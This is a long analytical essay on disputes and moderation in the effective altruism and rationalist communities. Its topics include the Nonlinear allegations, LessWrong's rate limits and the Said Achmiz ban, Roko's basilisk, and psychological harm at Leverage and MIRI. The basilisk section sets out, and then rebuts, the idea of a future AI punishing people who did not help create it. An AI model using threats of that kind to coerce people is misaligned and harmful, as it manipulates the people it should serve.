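The drug allegation is still disputed. Nonlinear says in its December reply that Woods asked only for legal medicine from a pharmacy, such as antibiotics and ADHD medication. But in the September summary that Spartz approved, the founders described the drugs as "productivity-related and recreational" and said they dropped the request when they learned that Alice would need a prescription. Pace's phrase "a variety of illegal drugs" probably made readers imagine something worse than the founders had asked for, but Nonlinear is also wrong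 to dismiss the whole claim as false.

The two sides also disagree about what the pay was worth. Brennan examined Nonlinear's accounts and found that about a quarter of the money it spent on Chloe went on things she needed for the job, such as flights, a car and a laptop, and another third went on rent. Employers don't usually count business flights as pay, and Chloe couldn't save the rent money or choose a cheaper room. But she had agreed to the arrangement, and Nonlinear had a written contract and recordings of her job interviews.

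Pace's general picture of two inexperienced workers who depended on their bosses for pay, housing and companionship has therefore held up better than many of his details. His comparisons with every other organisation in the field are almost impossible to test. Brennan gave up trying to decide whether the two women were right to fear retaliation, partly because it was unclear what should count as retaliation. In a follow-up, *Against Nonlinear*, Brennan criticised Nonlinear for neglecting legally required paperwork, among other things.

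### The case against the post

*Effective Aspersions*, published days after Nonlinear's reply, attacked Pace's methods. Its pseudonymous author, TracingWoodgrains, was a law student with no ties to either organisation. Most of the worst allegations concerned events where only five people were present. Pace spent months with two of them and, after he had chosen a publication date, a few hours with the other three. He could not establish what happened inside the house without asking the people who had been there, however much he cross-checked.

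TracingWoodgrains and Habryka then wrote a hypothetical case together, and TracingWoodgrains put it to three journalists. Katie Herzog said she would delay publication. Jesse Singal said he would press the accused for specifics, since they should be able to produce evidence quickly. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* warned against promising sources a publication date and said she would not let a deadline pressure her into publishing a story she was unhappy with, though she considered it a judgement call whether to allow extra time for a reply. Herzog and Singal employed TracingWoodgrains, but neither knew which dispute the question was about.

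*Effective Aspersions* also cites an investigation in the same community that gave the accused more protection. A panel examining complaints against the organiser of a local meetup had to tell him of the accusations promptly and let him propose witnesses. Its report left out the allegations it could not substantiate.

TracingWoodgrains concluded that Lightcone should retract the post and apologise. Habryka replied that most of the claims said to be false were correct, and asked readers to wait a week or two for Pace's response. Several commenters pointed out that Nonlinear had asked for the same thing. In a comment collected in *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, Pace wrote that he was investigating the two or three claims that most contradicted his post and intended to publish the results. Three months after Habryka's request, a reader noted that no response had appeared.

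Another defender argued that the ethics of investigative journalism is only one way to find the truth, and that a community also has to protect itself from manipulative people. The need for protection may justify a quick warning based on incomplete evidence, but Pace had spent six months building a detailed case.

Correcting the false claims and saying prominently which others remained in dispute would have been fairer to everyone. A full retraction would have gone too far, because it would have withdrawn facts that Nonlinear itself confirms. Pace did keep a list of edits, one of which removed Drew Spartz from the people Pace accused of intimidating staff. But when Brennan checked the post, it still gave the wrong month for Chloe's departure.

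### Showing critics' posts to organisations first

After the dispute, people on the forums argued about whether critics should always show a post to the organisation before publishing. Judging by Nonlinear's evidence, an extra week before publication would probably have corrected the claims about food, housing and the incubator. It would not have settled everything, because Nonlinear took three months to finish its full reply.

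Jeff Kaufman, who had promoted the practice on the EA Forum, meant it mainly as a courtesy between people on good or neutral terms, not for critics who feared retaliation or alleged mistreatment. But false allegations of mistreatment can do the most damage, so exempting such allegations entirely would deny the accused a reply when they badly need one. A critic who gives notice still need not make the changes the organisation wants.

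Advance notice can give the accused time to change how the events appear before the accusation is published. In 2023 the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus criticised a larger channel, Linus Tech Tips, for auctioning a prototype that belonged to a small company. Gamers Nexus deliberately gave no warning. Within three hours of the video's release, Linus Tech Tips emailed the company to ask for an invoice, and then announced that it had already agreed to compensate the company. With notice, Linus Tech Tips might have made the matter look settled before anyone saw the criticism.

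The practice is also harder on small critics than on large ones. A foundation can have staff negotiate over a draft for two weeks, but a graduate student who spent one evening writing about an organisation's research may give up after the third round of emails. Habryka thought requests for one more week, or one more review by the accused, had kept most people from investigating misconduct at all.

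How much notice an author should give therefore depends on the kind of post. Criticism based on public documents should need no advance notice, because the organisation can reply with the same documents. An author who alleges private misconduct should normally give the accused the factual claims and a fixed time to answer, but need not share the whole draft. If there is specific evidence that notice would endanger someone or lead to the destruction of records, the author can shorten or skip it, and should explain why in the post. A general feeling that the accused is a bad person does not justify this, since almost every accuser has it.

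### Anonymous critics and fear of funders

Before Pace's post, anonymous comments on the EA Forum had already accused Nonlinear of treating staff badly, but Pace did not think they had enough detail to justify keeping Woods out of his office. The pseudonymous accusations in his own post were more credible because he knew who Alice and Chloe were, had examined their records and had put his reputation behind the story. However, the pseudonyms also prevented readers from investigating Nonlinear's counterclaim that Alice had a history of accusing employers.

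Four interviewees would speak to Pace only if he promised not to share their information with the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team. Some of them expected that sharing it would hurt their chances of funding. Chana, a manager on the team, acknowledged that the team's role was not always clear.

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, which argued that research on threats to humanity's survival relied too heavily on a narrow, techno-utopian view of the future and should give the public more say. Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that some senior scholars had urged them not to publish, out of a similar fear that criticism of the movement's central figures would cost them and their institutions money. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute.

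The authors did not know whether funders would have punished anyone. Reviewers might also have opposed publication because they thought the paper was weak. The forum's users gave Cremer's post many upvotes, and in 2022 the movement offered about $100,000 in prizes for criticism of itself. But researchers could not tell from the upvotes or the prizes how criticising a particular funder would affect their next application.

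Funders could address that more directly by promising in writing not to hold criticism against applicants, giving reasons when they reject a recent critic, and letting someone outside the foundation review the decision. They could reject bad projects as before. Researchers who depend on one foundation for most of their income might still hesitate to criticise it, because a grant-maker can dislike an applicant without saying so.

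In 2023 a group calling itself Omega published critiques of two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and Conjecture. Its members said that signing their names would be professionally unwise. Their anonymity was a greater problem for their claims about management and working conditions, which readers could not check, than for their arguments about published research and the money spent on it. Anonymous critics can reduce this problem by asking someone readers trust to verify their access to inside information and describe their conflicts of interest without naming them.

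### Libel threats and subpoenas

Many forum readers considered Spartz's threat to sue unacceptable, and one wrote that it reduced their sympathy for Nonlinear by about 98%. TracingWoodgrains answered that going to court is a legitimate response to a damaging falsehood. *Effective Aspersions* explains that people in the United States can be liable for repeating someone else's defamatory claim, including one made by an employee, even if they name the source, and that calling a factual allegation an opinion does not protect them.

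American law also protects critics. Truth is a complete defence, and the person suing must show that the author was at least negligent. Public figures must show that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A commenter on *Effective Aspersions* argued that the famous successful libel cases, such as those against the broadcaster Alex Jones, involved far more extreme lies than anything in Pace's post.

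A libel threat, like an unenforceable contract clause, can silence people who cannot afford to fight it in court. Habryka said Lightcone, with an annual budget of $3 million to $4 million, could pay for a defence. Alice and Chloe probably could not have paid for one. Some states let courts dismiss a baseless suit early and make the plaintiff pay the critic's costs, which helps, but the critic still has to find a lawyer first.

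A legal threat that identifies three false sentences and attaches the evidence lets the author correct them, whereas a demand to withdraw all criticism, or a claim for ruinous damages with no evidence, mainly frightens people. Spartz's email falls between the two, since he wanted time to supply evidence but also called his legal case "unambiguous". An author who receives a legal threat should ask for the evidence at once and check the disputed claims with a lawyer before publishing.

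Large companies can also put pressure on critics without accusing them of anything. In 2025, while Elon Musk was fighting in court to stop it from restructuring, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home. In it, OpenAI asked for his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted records of every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

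Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

Kwon's explanation justifies asking about money from Musk, but not the much broader demands for conversations with legislators and the press. OpenAI could have limited its requests to payments from Musk and communications with him or his representatives, which would have answered its question without exposing the groups' other sources. Sources may stop talking to a watchdog if they think a company can obtain their messages, even if a court would not enforce the demand. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas and said he might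 be risking his career by doing so.

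## Moderating a forum without silencing critics

The people who run the field's two main forums often take part in the disputes posted there. Lightcone, whose staff published the accusations against Nonlinear, runs LessWrong, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum. Both have to keep out spam, abuse and a growing volume of poor AI-generated text, and the tools they use for this can also hide arguments that are merely unwelcome.

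### How votes decide what people read

Users of both forums vote posts and comments up or down. The resulting score, called karma, helps determine what appears prominently, and authors accumulate karma from everything they write. People with more karma cast heavier votes. A LessWrong help page by the user jimrandomh and others lists the same weights as the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
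|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If eight newcomers to LessWrong upvote a comment and one user with 10,000 karma strongly downvotes it, their votes add up to −1. LessWrong defends the weights in its FAQ as giving more influence to people who have earned the community's trust. But people earn karma by writing what existing members like, so the weights also favour established opinion. In the EA Forum debate *Vote power should scale with karma*, one defender said they had rarely seen strong downvotes suppress good posts, but conceded that the system could go wrong if high-karma users represented an old orthodoxy.

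Both forums also have a separate agreement vote, so readers can mark a comment as useful but wrong. On LessWrong this vote doesn't affect karma, but one user warned that comments with many disagreement votes soon attract ordinary downvotes as well. In the EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, moderators ask users not to strongly downvote a post just because they disagree with it. The moderators will almost certainly ban anyone who mass-downvotes a person's posts or votes from several accounts, and they discourage organisations from asking staff to downvote criticism. Votes are normally private even from moderators, who look at them only when they suspect abuse.

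### Limits on how often a user can post

LessWrong automatically slows down users whose writing gets too many downvotes. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* lists the thresholds as of January 2025. "Recent karma" means the net votes from other people on a user's last 20 posts and comments.

| User's karma | Minimum downvoters | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total below 5 | None | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
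| Total −1 or lower | None | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | None | 3 comments a day |
| Recent −1 or lower | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent −5 or lower | 4 | 1 comment a day |
| Recent −15 or lower | 4 | 1 post a week; also 1 comment every three days if total is 500 or lower |
| −30 or lower in the last month, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 comment a week |
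| Recent −30, −45 or −60, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 post every two, three or four weeks |

A single post that falls to −15 or −45 can also trigger a limit on new posts. According to a later note, the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative total karma, though several of the listed thresholds don't include that condition. The EA Forum adopted LessWrong's automatic limits in August 2025, and its team expected to adjust them.

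The minimum number of downvoters should stop one angry person from silencing another, but it works badly for people who comment a lot. Suppose a user has recent karma of 3, and four people have each downvoted one of her last 20 comments. One strong downvote worth nine points takes her to −6, and the listed thresholds then limit her to one comment a day. The designer of the limits acknowledged this flaw.

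The designer also argued that most people who blame their downvotes on unpopular opinions have argued poorly or repeated an old debate. Well-argued attacks on LessWrong's consensus have been among its most upvoted posts. Even so, the limits encourage caution. One user advised others to post bland comments that nobody would vote on, to push the unpopular ones out of the last 20. When a team member wrote that few people were affected, another user, who had waited seven days to be allowed to comment, disagreed. The team member then called such a harsh limit for a single exchange "quite bad".

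It would help to impose a limit only if about two-thirds of the votes are negative, and to have a human moderator promptly review each limit, as an EA Forum user proposed. Counting voters instead of points would make it much harder for a few powerful users to silence someone.

### Authors who moderate their own critics

LessWrong also lets authors moderate the comments on their own posts. They need 50 karma to do so on personal posts and 2,000 on frontpage posts, according to *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (Davis, 2026). They can delete a comment, delete a whole thread without trace, or ban a user from one or all of the author's posts. The forum introduced these powers in 2018 with *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, partly because its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to be able to delete comments on his own posts.

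Said Achmiz, a frequent commenter, objected that invisible deletions were "a recipe for disaster" and asked for a public record. LessWrong now publishes a log of deleted comments and restricted users. Few readers check this separate page, so someone reading a post may still not realise that its author has excluded the best critic.

Another user argued that authors are most likely to be biased when judging their own critics. A moderator answered that a banned critic could write a separate post, but fewer readers of the original will find it. Ben Pace, who also moderates LessWrong, shared the worry about lost criticism but gave a reason for letting authors ban commenters. He believed that one occasional commenter had stolen money from another, and that the victim should not have to host that person's replies. Pace suggested displaying critics' response posts prominently beneath the original.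 Achmiz preferred an "ignore" button, which hides a person's comments only from the reader who uses it. That would be enough for an author who finds someone unpleasant, but harassment would still justify a ban.

### Visibility and bans

A forum can limit how many people see a post without removing it. LessWrong's front page shows only posts that its moderators consider broadly relevant, timeless and meant to explain rather than persuade. The site classes posts about the community or about LessWrong itself as "personal" and hides them from the main list by default. This rule applies whatever view a post takes, but it gives complaints about how the moderators run the site a smaller initial audience. The EA Forum keeps posts for or against political candidates off its front page, along with policy posts that have little to do with its main causes. It also holds back a new user's first post until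 someone has checked it.

In a later addition to *An update to our policies on revealing personal information*, the EA Forum's moderators described a milder measure for anonymous accusations without evidence, which is to reply with a reminder that anyone could have written the accusation. This leaves the claim where other witnesses can find it.

EA Forum moderators can remove unnecessary rudeness, harassment, deliberate misinformation, advocacy of serious harm, and information they consider hazardous. A ban applies to the person, not just the account. According to *Some moderation team principles*, a moderator must consult the team before banning anyone. On LessWrong, the head moderator, Oliver Habryka, can decide alone. A site-wide ban there also removes the user's votes.

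### Criticism that upsets people

A comment can upset an author because it is true, it is insulting, it seems to demand an answer, or the same person has left dozens like it. Moderators who treat all of these as problems of tone may protect authors from accurate criticism.

Davis, a LessWrong author, argues that on a forum devoted to finding the truth, people should be able to object that a comment is false or irrelevant, but not that it hurts. If an error was too small to be worth correcting, the author could have left out the sentence containing it. Readers can downvote a pointless question, and someone other than the author can answer a good one. Davis also thinks people can learn to bear criticism. The writer Duncan Sabien had called this capacity "emotional tallness", which suggests that it is fixed, so Davis prefers to compare it to strength.

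Habryka set out the opposing view in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025). He guesses that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it. If so, a critic who spends an hour a day asking questions creates five hours of work for other people. Authors who can't keep up look evasive, and some stop posting. The forum then loses their ideas and their criticism of other people's ideas.

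Davis replies that checking work is usually easier than producing it, so asking questions will always take less effort than answering them, and that an honest author should welcome the help. This is a good reason not to ban hard questions, but answering them still takes the author's time. A limit on the number of comments per post can reduce that burden without anyone having to judge the critic's opinions.

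The two sides also disagree about whether critics can soften their tone without weakening their point. A commenter on the ban announcement thought that people who cannot be both candid and considerate lack the skill. Another user tested this by rewriting a harsh comment by Achmiz about religion. The new version made the same claims in 166 fewer characters and, by the user's own rating, reduced the rudeness from 8 out of 10 to 4 or 5. One example cannot settle the question, but here the harshness evidently added little to the argument.

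Other criticism hurts however politely it is phrased. In an earlier LessWrong debate, one participant wanted to be able to call an organisation's way of reaching its conclusions untrustworthy, and found that the gentler wordings people suggested left this out. Another replied that, with billions of dollars at stake, many readers would hear such a claim as an attack. This second participant admitted that tense arguments ruined their sleep, and that this was a selfish reason to want fewer of them. Moderators can ask a critic to drop an insult, but they should protect an allegation that a funder's interests have distorted someone's research, even though it may hurt far more.

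Nobody seems to have measured whether harsh commenters reduce criticism overall. Measuring this would require knowing who stopped writing, why, and what they would have written. Habryka worries about losing authors, while Davis argues that banning a demanding critic selects for people who don't care whether they are right.

### From warnings to a three-year ban

Achmiz had been commenting since 2010. He often asked authors for a definition or an example and kept pressing if the answer did not satisfy him. He also built GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, and an online edition of Yudkowsky's main essays. The moderators valued this work and say it made them much slower to ban him. They first warned him around 2017. In 2018 they threatened to suspend him for a month if he again asked an author for extensive explanations while offering little in return.

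In 2023 Achmiz clashed with Sabien across many posts. Sabien published an essay that one moderator, Raymond Arnold, read as a thinly veiled campaign against Achmiz, who could not reply beneath it because Sabien had blocked him. Arnold described both men as among the most complained-about users on the site. In *moderation notes re recent said duncan threads* (2023), he suspended both until they either committed to changing their behaviour or accepted a technical restriction. Achmiz was eventually limited to three comments per post per week for three months. Arnold also proposed that authors who try to set rules for the whole site should have to let everyone comment, which would have stopped Sabien from excluding Achmiz.

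Arnold thought most of Achmiz's comments were reasonable and that the problem was the pattern. If moderators act against behaviour that scores 3 on a scale of badness, someone who repeatedly scores 2.9 can do a lot of damage without ever reaching that threshold. Anyone who complains about one of the comments then seems to be overreacting.

According to Habryka, Achmiz behaved better for a few months after the limit and then went back to condemning authors who used their moderation powers. In 2025 an author banned him from commenting, and Achmiz responded on his own page, where he and others called the author a coward. Habryka then banned him from the site for three years. He wrote that he had spent around a hundred hours almost every year since about 2018 trying to change Achmiz's behaviour.

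Habryka mainly accused Achmiz of implying that authors who didn't answer him were ignorant or dishonest, then denying that he had judged anyone. Other users could hardly ignore Achmiz's questions, because readers would see that they were unanswered. Habryka also suspected that a handful of very active users cast most of the votes deep in such threads, giving authors a false impression of what the community thought.

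He also argued that misconduct which is hard to catch needs a harsher penalty. If someone has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter them. This arithmetic works for burglary, where everyone agrees on what the offence is. It works poorly for hidden scorn, because a moderator can easily imagine scorn that isn't there, and a harsh penalty does the most damage to people the moderator has misread.

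### What the critics of the ban found

Davis, a friend and collaborator of Achmiz, published an 18,000-word critique in May 2026, arguing that the site-wide ban was unnecessary because authors could already exclude Achmiz from their own posts, and eight had done so. Davis also disputes Habryka's account of Achmiz's views. Habryka quoted Achmiz as writing in 2020 that authors are always obliged to answer requests for clarification. But on the day he wrote that, Achmiz also explained that the answer could come from someone else or in later work, and in 2023 he told people to downvote and ignore comments they thought useless.

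The evidence that Achmiz drove away leading authors is mixed. Habryka had named several, including the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander told Davis that he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz and recalled no personal experience with him. Habryka answered that they had discussed Achmiz around 2019, and Alexander said he trusted Habryka's memory. Jacob Falkovich, whom Habryka also named, had written in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz had become positive. But Sabien said he had withheld a post because of Achmiz, and at least four other authors complained publicly about him. Two of those four either did not want a site-wide ban or thought author-level bans were a good solution. Habryka says he would have made the same decision without any complaints from prominent authors.

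Davis also points out a contradiction in how LessWrong treats hostility. Habryka complained that Achmiz hid his disdain, and said that open disdain would have been easier to handle. Yet when Davis openly accused the moderators of pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that such language could lead to a ban on other threads. Moderators could resolve this by letting critics state negative judgements plainly, as long as they explain them and leave out the abuse.

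Achmiz objected that Habryka had treated a disagreement about the forum's rules as a failure to learn them. That fairly describes much of the dispute but doesn't settle it, because a forum can enforce a rule that a member rejects.

The moderators had good reason to restrict someone who had taken up so much of their time, but they did not need to remove him from every discussion. The 2023 limit had worked for a while, and they could have made it permanent. Authors would then have had to deal with at most three of his comments a week on each post. The limit would not have stopped him from criticising people who blocked him, but such criticism on his own page is hard to tell apart from ordinary dissent.

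### Warnings, reasons and appeals

The warnings to Achmiz were sincere and very long, but several asked him to change his manner in a way he either could not recognise or did not accept. He told the moderators he would follow specific rules, and "no more than three comments on each post" is a rule he could obey and outsiders could check. Moderators sometimes need to act on a pattern that no single comment reveals, as LessWrong did when it banned Brent Dill mainly for how he argued. In such cases they should publish several examples, describe what an acceptable version would have looked like, and let someone else decide whether the pattern is real.

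Habryka gave far more detailed reasons than most forums do. He let Achmiz publish a reply and answer questions in one thread for two weeks. He rejected the idea of recruiting independent judges, because good ones would be expensive and committees often do careless work to make a decision look defensible. He wanted users to be able to argue with the person responsible. Anyone still dissatisfied could leave, or try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him.

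Having one responsible person works well for ordinary decisions but poorly when that person is the critic's main target. Habryka promised that users could post their disagreement with his decisions. In September 2025, a user named Sting published a question asking which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed it from the site's listings and turned it into a comment under his own announcement, saying he didn't want to reargue the case across many posts after spending more than 60 hours on the first. Davis searched LessWrong's records and found no other case in which moderators had unlisted an established user's personal post over the author's objections. Habryka did not have to answer every new post, so his workload was a weak reason to hide one. Davis's much longer attack remained on LessWrong, however, which shows that the moderators tolerated severe criticism of themselves.

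Complaints about LessWrong's team go to a user called Vaniver, who sits on Lightcone's board and publicly defended the ban. An appeal would be more credible if it went to someone who had not taken part in the dispute.

The EA Forum has shown how a moderation team can review a contested ban. Its moderators banned a user for a month over a post that asked whether murdering a meat-eater could be ethical. After other users appealed, three members of the team who had not made the original decision reviewed it. The reviewers disagreed about whether a philosophical question broke the rule against advocating serious harm. They lifted the ban but, mainly because of the user's earlier poor posts and apparent lie about a second account, limited the user to one comment every three days and one post a week for three weeks. They also apologised for a rushed notice that had left out those reasons. However,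 they refused to republish the post, so readers could not judge it for themselves.

In another case, about suspicious voting, some EA Forum moderators had conflicts of interest with the user involved, so the team gave those deciding the case only anonymised information. Anonymising is harder when the evidence is a famous person's writing, but reviewers can at least read the disputed comments without the names and votes. The forum accepts appeals through a form, which people can submit anonymously or on someone else's behalf. According to its guide, it was still working on a process to ensure that someone outside the moderation team reviewed each appeal.

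A reviewer would only need to examine long bans of established users and any restrictions on criticism of the moderators, not every deleted insult.

### Roko's basilisk

Moderators sometimes remove a text because the idea in it might harm readers. The best-known case began on LessWrong in July 2010, when a user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. The AI would want to have existed sooner so that it could do more good. If people in 2010 expected to be punished for not helping, some would help, so the AI might have a reason to carry out the punishment. The threat could not influence anyone who had never heard of the argument, so reading about it supposedly put a person in danger. People later named the idea after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

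The argument has serious weaknesses. Once the AI exists, punishing people uses resources and cannot change what they already did. The AI would have to be committed to carrying out the threat anyway, and people in 2010 would have to predict its behaviour well enough for the threat to affect them. If they refuse to give in to such threats, the AI gains nothing by threatening them.

Roko mentioned that the idea had given nightmares to someone at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. Yudkowsky, its co-founder, called Roko an idiot in a furious reply and deleted the post and its comments. He then banned discussion of the subject on LessWrong for about five years.

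The ban made the idea famous. The sceptics' site RationalWiki wrote about it at length, and in 2014 the online magazine Slate called it "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time". Many outsiders concluded that Yudkowsky believed the argument and was hiding it. In a comment on Reddit that year, he denied ever thinking it was correct. He said he had been shocked that someone who believed he had found a dangerous idea would immediately publish it, and had worried that related ideas might be harmful and benefit nobody. He also admitted that shouting at Roko and deleting the post had been very foolish.

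The ban also prevented people from seeing the rebuttals. Readers already frightened by the argument could not ask on LessWrong why it was wrong, and the moderators' alarm gave them a reason to think it was right.

A warning above collapsed text would have let anxious readers avoid the details. It would have made some people curious, but far fewer than a five-year ban did. The EA Forum already encodes some personal information instead of deleting it, and a forum could do the same with a distressing argument and show a short rebuttal beside the warning.

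Moderators who are unsure whether an idea is dangerous can hide it for a few days while two or three people with relevant knowledge read it. They should tell the author when they will decide, because an open-ended delay amounts to deletion. In the basilisk case, a short delay would also have given Yudkowsky time to calm down.

Restricting access for longer makes sense for information that could help someone hurt other people, such as instructions for making a pathogen, because specialists can study it while others can't misuse it. If an idea's only known danger is that it frightens readers, restricting access has the same drawback as a ban, because the people who most need the rebuttal may be unable to read it. The EA Forum's rule against "information hazards that concern us" does not distinguish between these cases, or between a frightening argument and a post by a user in crisis, where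 the urgent question is whether the author is safe.

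## Preventing psychological harm in close-knit, high-stakes groups

Some AI safety researchers spend their working days thinking about frightening arguments that most forum readers soon put aside, and they do so alongside colleagues who are also their housemates and closest friends. In 2021, two former members of research groups in the San Francisco Bay Area published accounts of the psychological harm they had suffered in this environment. Others who had been there disputed the causes and some of the facts.

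### Two accounts from 2021

Leverage Research, a nonprofit founded in 2011, tried to make people far more capable by studying how they think. It grew out of effective altruism and the rationalist community, the social network around LessWrong, and the original organisation broke up in 2019. *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) quotes parts of an account that Zoe Curzi, a former employee, published in October 2021. A supervisor told Curzi that Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, was probably the best philosopher who had ever lived. The plan for saving the world depended on "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks". Curzi described symptoms of trauma and wrote that she needed years after leaving to trust her own judgement again. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous LessWrong post from September 2021, describes a belief within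 the group that no other organisation had any chance of saving the world.

Other former members remembered Leverage differently. One called it the best intellectual environment of their life and said the worst part was hostility from outsiders, including hate mail. The same person knew of at least two colleagues who had had much worse experiences. Leverage's own inquiry, published in 2022, estimated that three to five of about 45 people had had very negative experiences. Some of the unhappiest former members would not talk to the investigators, so the inquiry may have missed some of the harm. Leverage also offered to reimburse former staff for therapy.

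Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote that most of what people found disturbing about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR, which taught reasoning workshops. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode in which she believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world. She had taken psychedelic drugs to try to fix several psychological problems at once, which she later called overly ambitious. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and then had months of severe depression. She wrote that at least three other people in the same social circle also went to psychiatric hospitals, and that at least one of them had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She nonetheless did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

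### How such groups might cause harm

People who think humanity may have only a few years left can find it hard to justify taking time off. In early 2017, MIRI's and CFAR's leaders began to expect human-level AI much sooner than before. Taylor says people told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. After more than a year of hearing that a blog post could help destroy the world, she came to believe that her own thoughts could do the same. Her follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), adds that her job included thinking about whether a future AI might torture enormous numbers of people, which MIRI considered unlikely but terrible enough to affect its decisions. Taylor regards her delusion that she was creating hell as a natural extension of her work on AI torture.

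The same belief can also help people. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people connected with groups around the rationalist community. One of them, Mike Blume, was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a shared home for young rationalists. He got up in the morning because he thought the future depended on his learning to program. The house helped him gain skills and a more stable life, although he doubted that anyone could live on that motivation forever.

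Secrecy can cut people off from anyone who might tell them that a fear is exaggerated. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because even the existence of a secret project could be sensitive. They were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. Taylor complains that staff could not judge whether these rules were necessary, because the rules hid the relevant information. She took one exchange to imply that MIRI already knew how to build human-level AI and that she could work out how just by thinking. If colleagues had been free to discuss their work with her, they might have corrected that impression within minutes. MIRI kept technical results secret because it believed that publishing them could speed up dangerous AI, but that reason doesn't apply to a researcher's distress about her work.

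A person who depends on one group for a salary, a home and friends risks losing all three by objecting. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups, told Brennan that the same organisation can be very good for one person and very bad for another. She thinks a major difference is whether the person feels secure enough to push back or leave. Many members of the worst groups Brennan studied were unemployed, mentally ill or barely able to afford a place to sleep.

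Managers who also act as therapists learn things about their staff that no employer needs to know. People at Leverage and CFAR practised "debugging", in which one person helped another find and change whatever was holding them back. Curzi wrote that Leverage's trainers did this with people they lived with or whose funding they decided, and that juniors never debugged their superiors. According to Taylor, Anna Salamon, who then ran CFAR, did much of the debugging around MIRI and CFAR. Taylor also heard that CFAR mixed debugging with conversations about workplace conflicts that could end in someone leaving. If an employee objects to a plan in such a conversation, the manager may look for a psychological block behind the objection. The employee may also agree to things just to end the session.

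Experiments on one's own mind can go wrong even when no manager is present. Leverage researchers tried to discover what they "really" believed by firmly intending to tell the truth and then saying whatever came out. Brennan explains that someone briefly irritated with a partner might say in such a session that they did not love the partner, and then end the relationship. Some researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for influences that pass unconsciously between people, and over time many took the idea more literally. Eventually, people had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to fetch the groceries.

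These researchers had little contact with anything that could prove them wrong. CFAR, by contrast, mostly tried its techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that did not seem to help. Brennan also found that the Leverage teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to stay more functional than teams that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. Taylor's case also involved drugs and lost sleep, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

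### The dispute over Taylor's account

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. People disagreed more sharply about how typical those experiences were and what had caused them. When a pseudonymous commenter wrote that CFAR's staff spent most of their time together and looked down on outsiders, a former colleague answered that this did not match their experience at all, and that their friendships outside the community had grown while they worked there. Another person, who had worked at both MIRI and CFAR and had not much enjoyed either, was confident that Leverage had harmed more people and in a different way.

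The most influential reply came from the blogger Scott Alexander, who is also a psychiatrist. He attributed the psychoses mainly to the circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who regarded mainstream society as deeply corrupt. Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all his points and was biased in favour of psychiatry. Taylor answered him in *Occupational Infohazards*:

| Alexander's claim | Taylor's answer |
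|---|---|
| Vassar's circle caused the cluster of psychoses | Two other people who had been psychotic and had talked with Vassar a lot said he was not the main cause. A third said a fixation on Vassar had helped to trigger an episode, but had spoken with him very little |
| It encouraged people to take psychedelics | She took them before she knew Vassar well. He recommended them to one person but told another to take fewer drugs |
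| It discouraged psychiatric treatment | Friends cared for her at home for about a week and then, in contact with Vassar, sent her to hospital |
| Most of those affected belonged to Vassar's circle or an offshoot of it | At least two former MIRI employees who had little to do with either also became psychotic |

Alexander later talked to Vassar, who rejected his explanation. They agreed that several related psychoses had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, and Alexander accepted that Vassar might not have been central to that part. He still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly started ideas that others then spread, but Vassar denied this. Taylor guessed, with great uncertainty, that MIRI's leaders had influenced her more than Vassar had, but she thought the group's structure mattered more than any individual.

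### What testimony can establish without a comparison group

Personal accounts are good evidence about events that several people witnessed, especially when people who otherwise disagree confirm them. They can also show that a particular kind of harm is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because people whose jobs are only mildly stressful seldom write about them.

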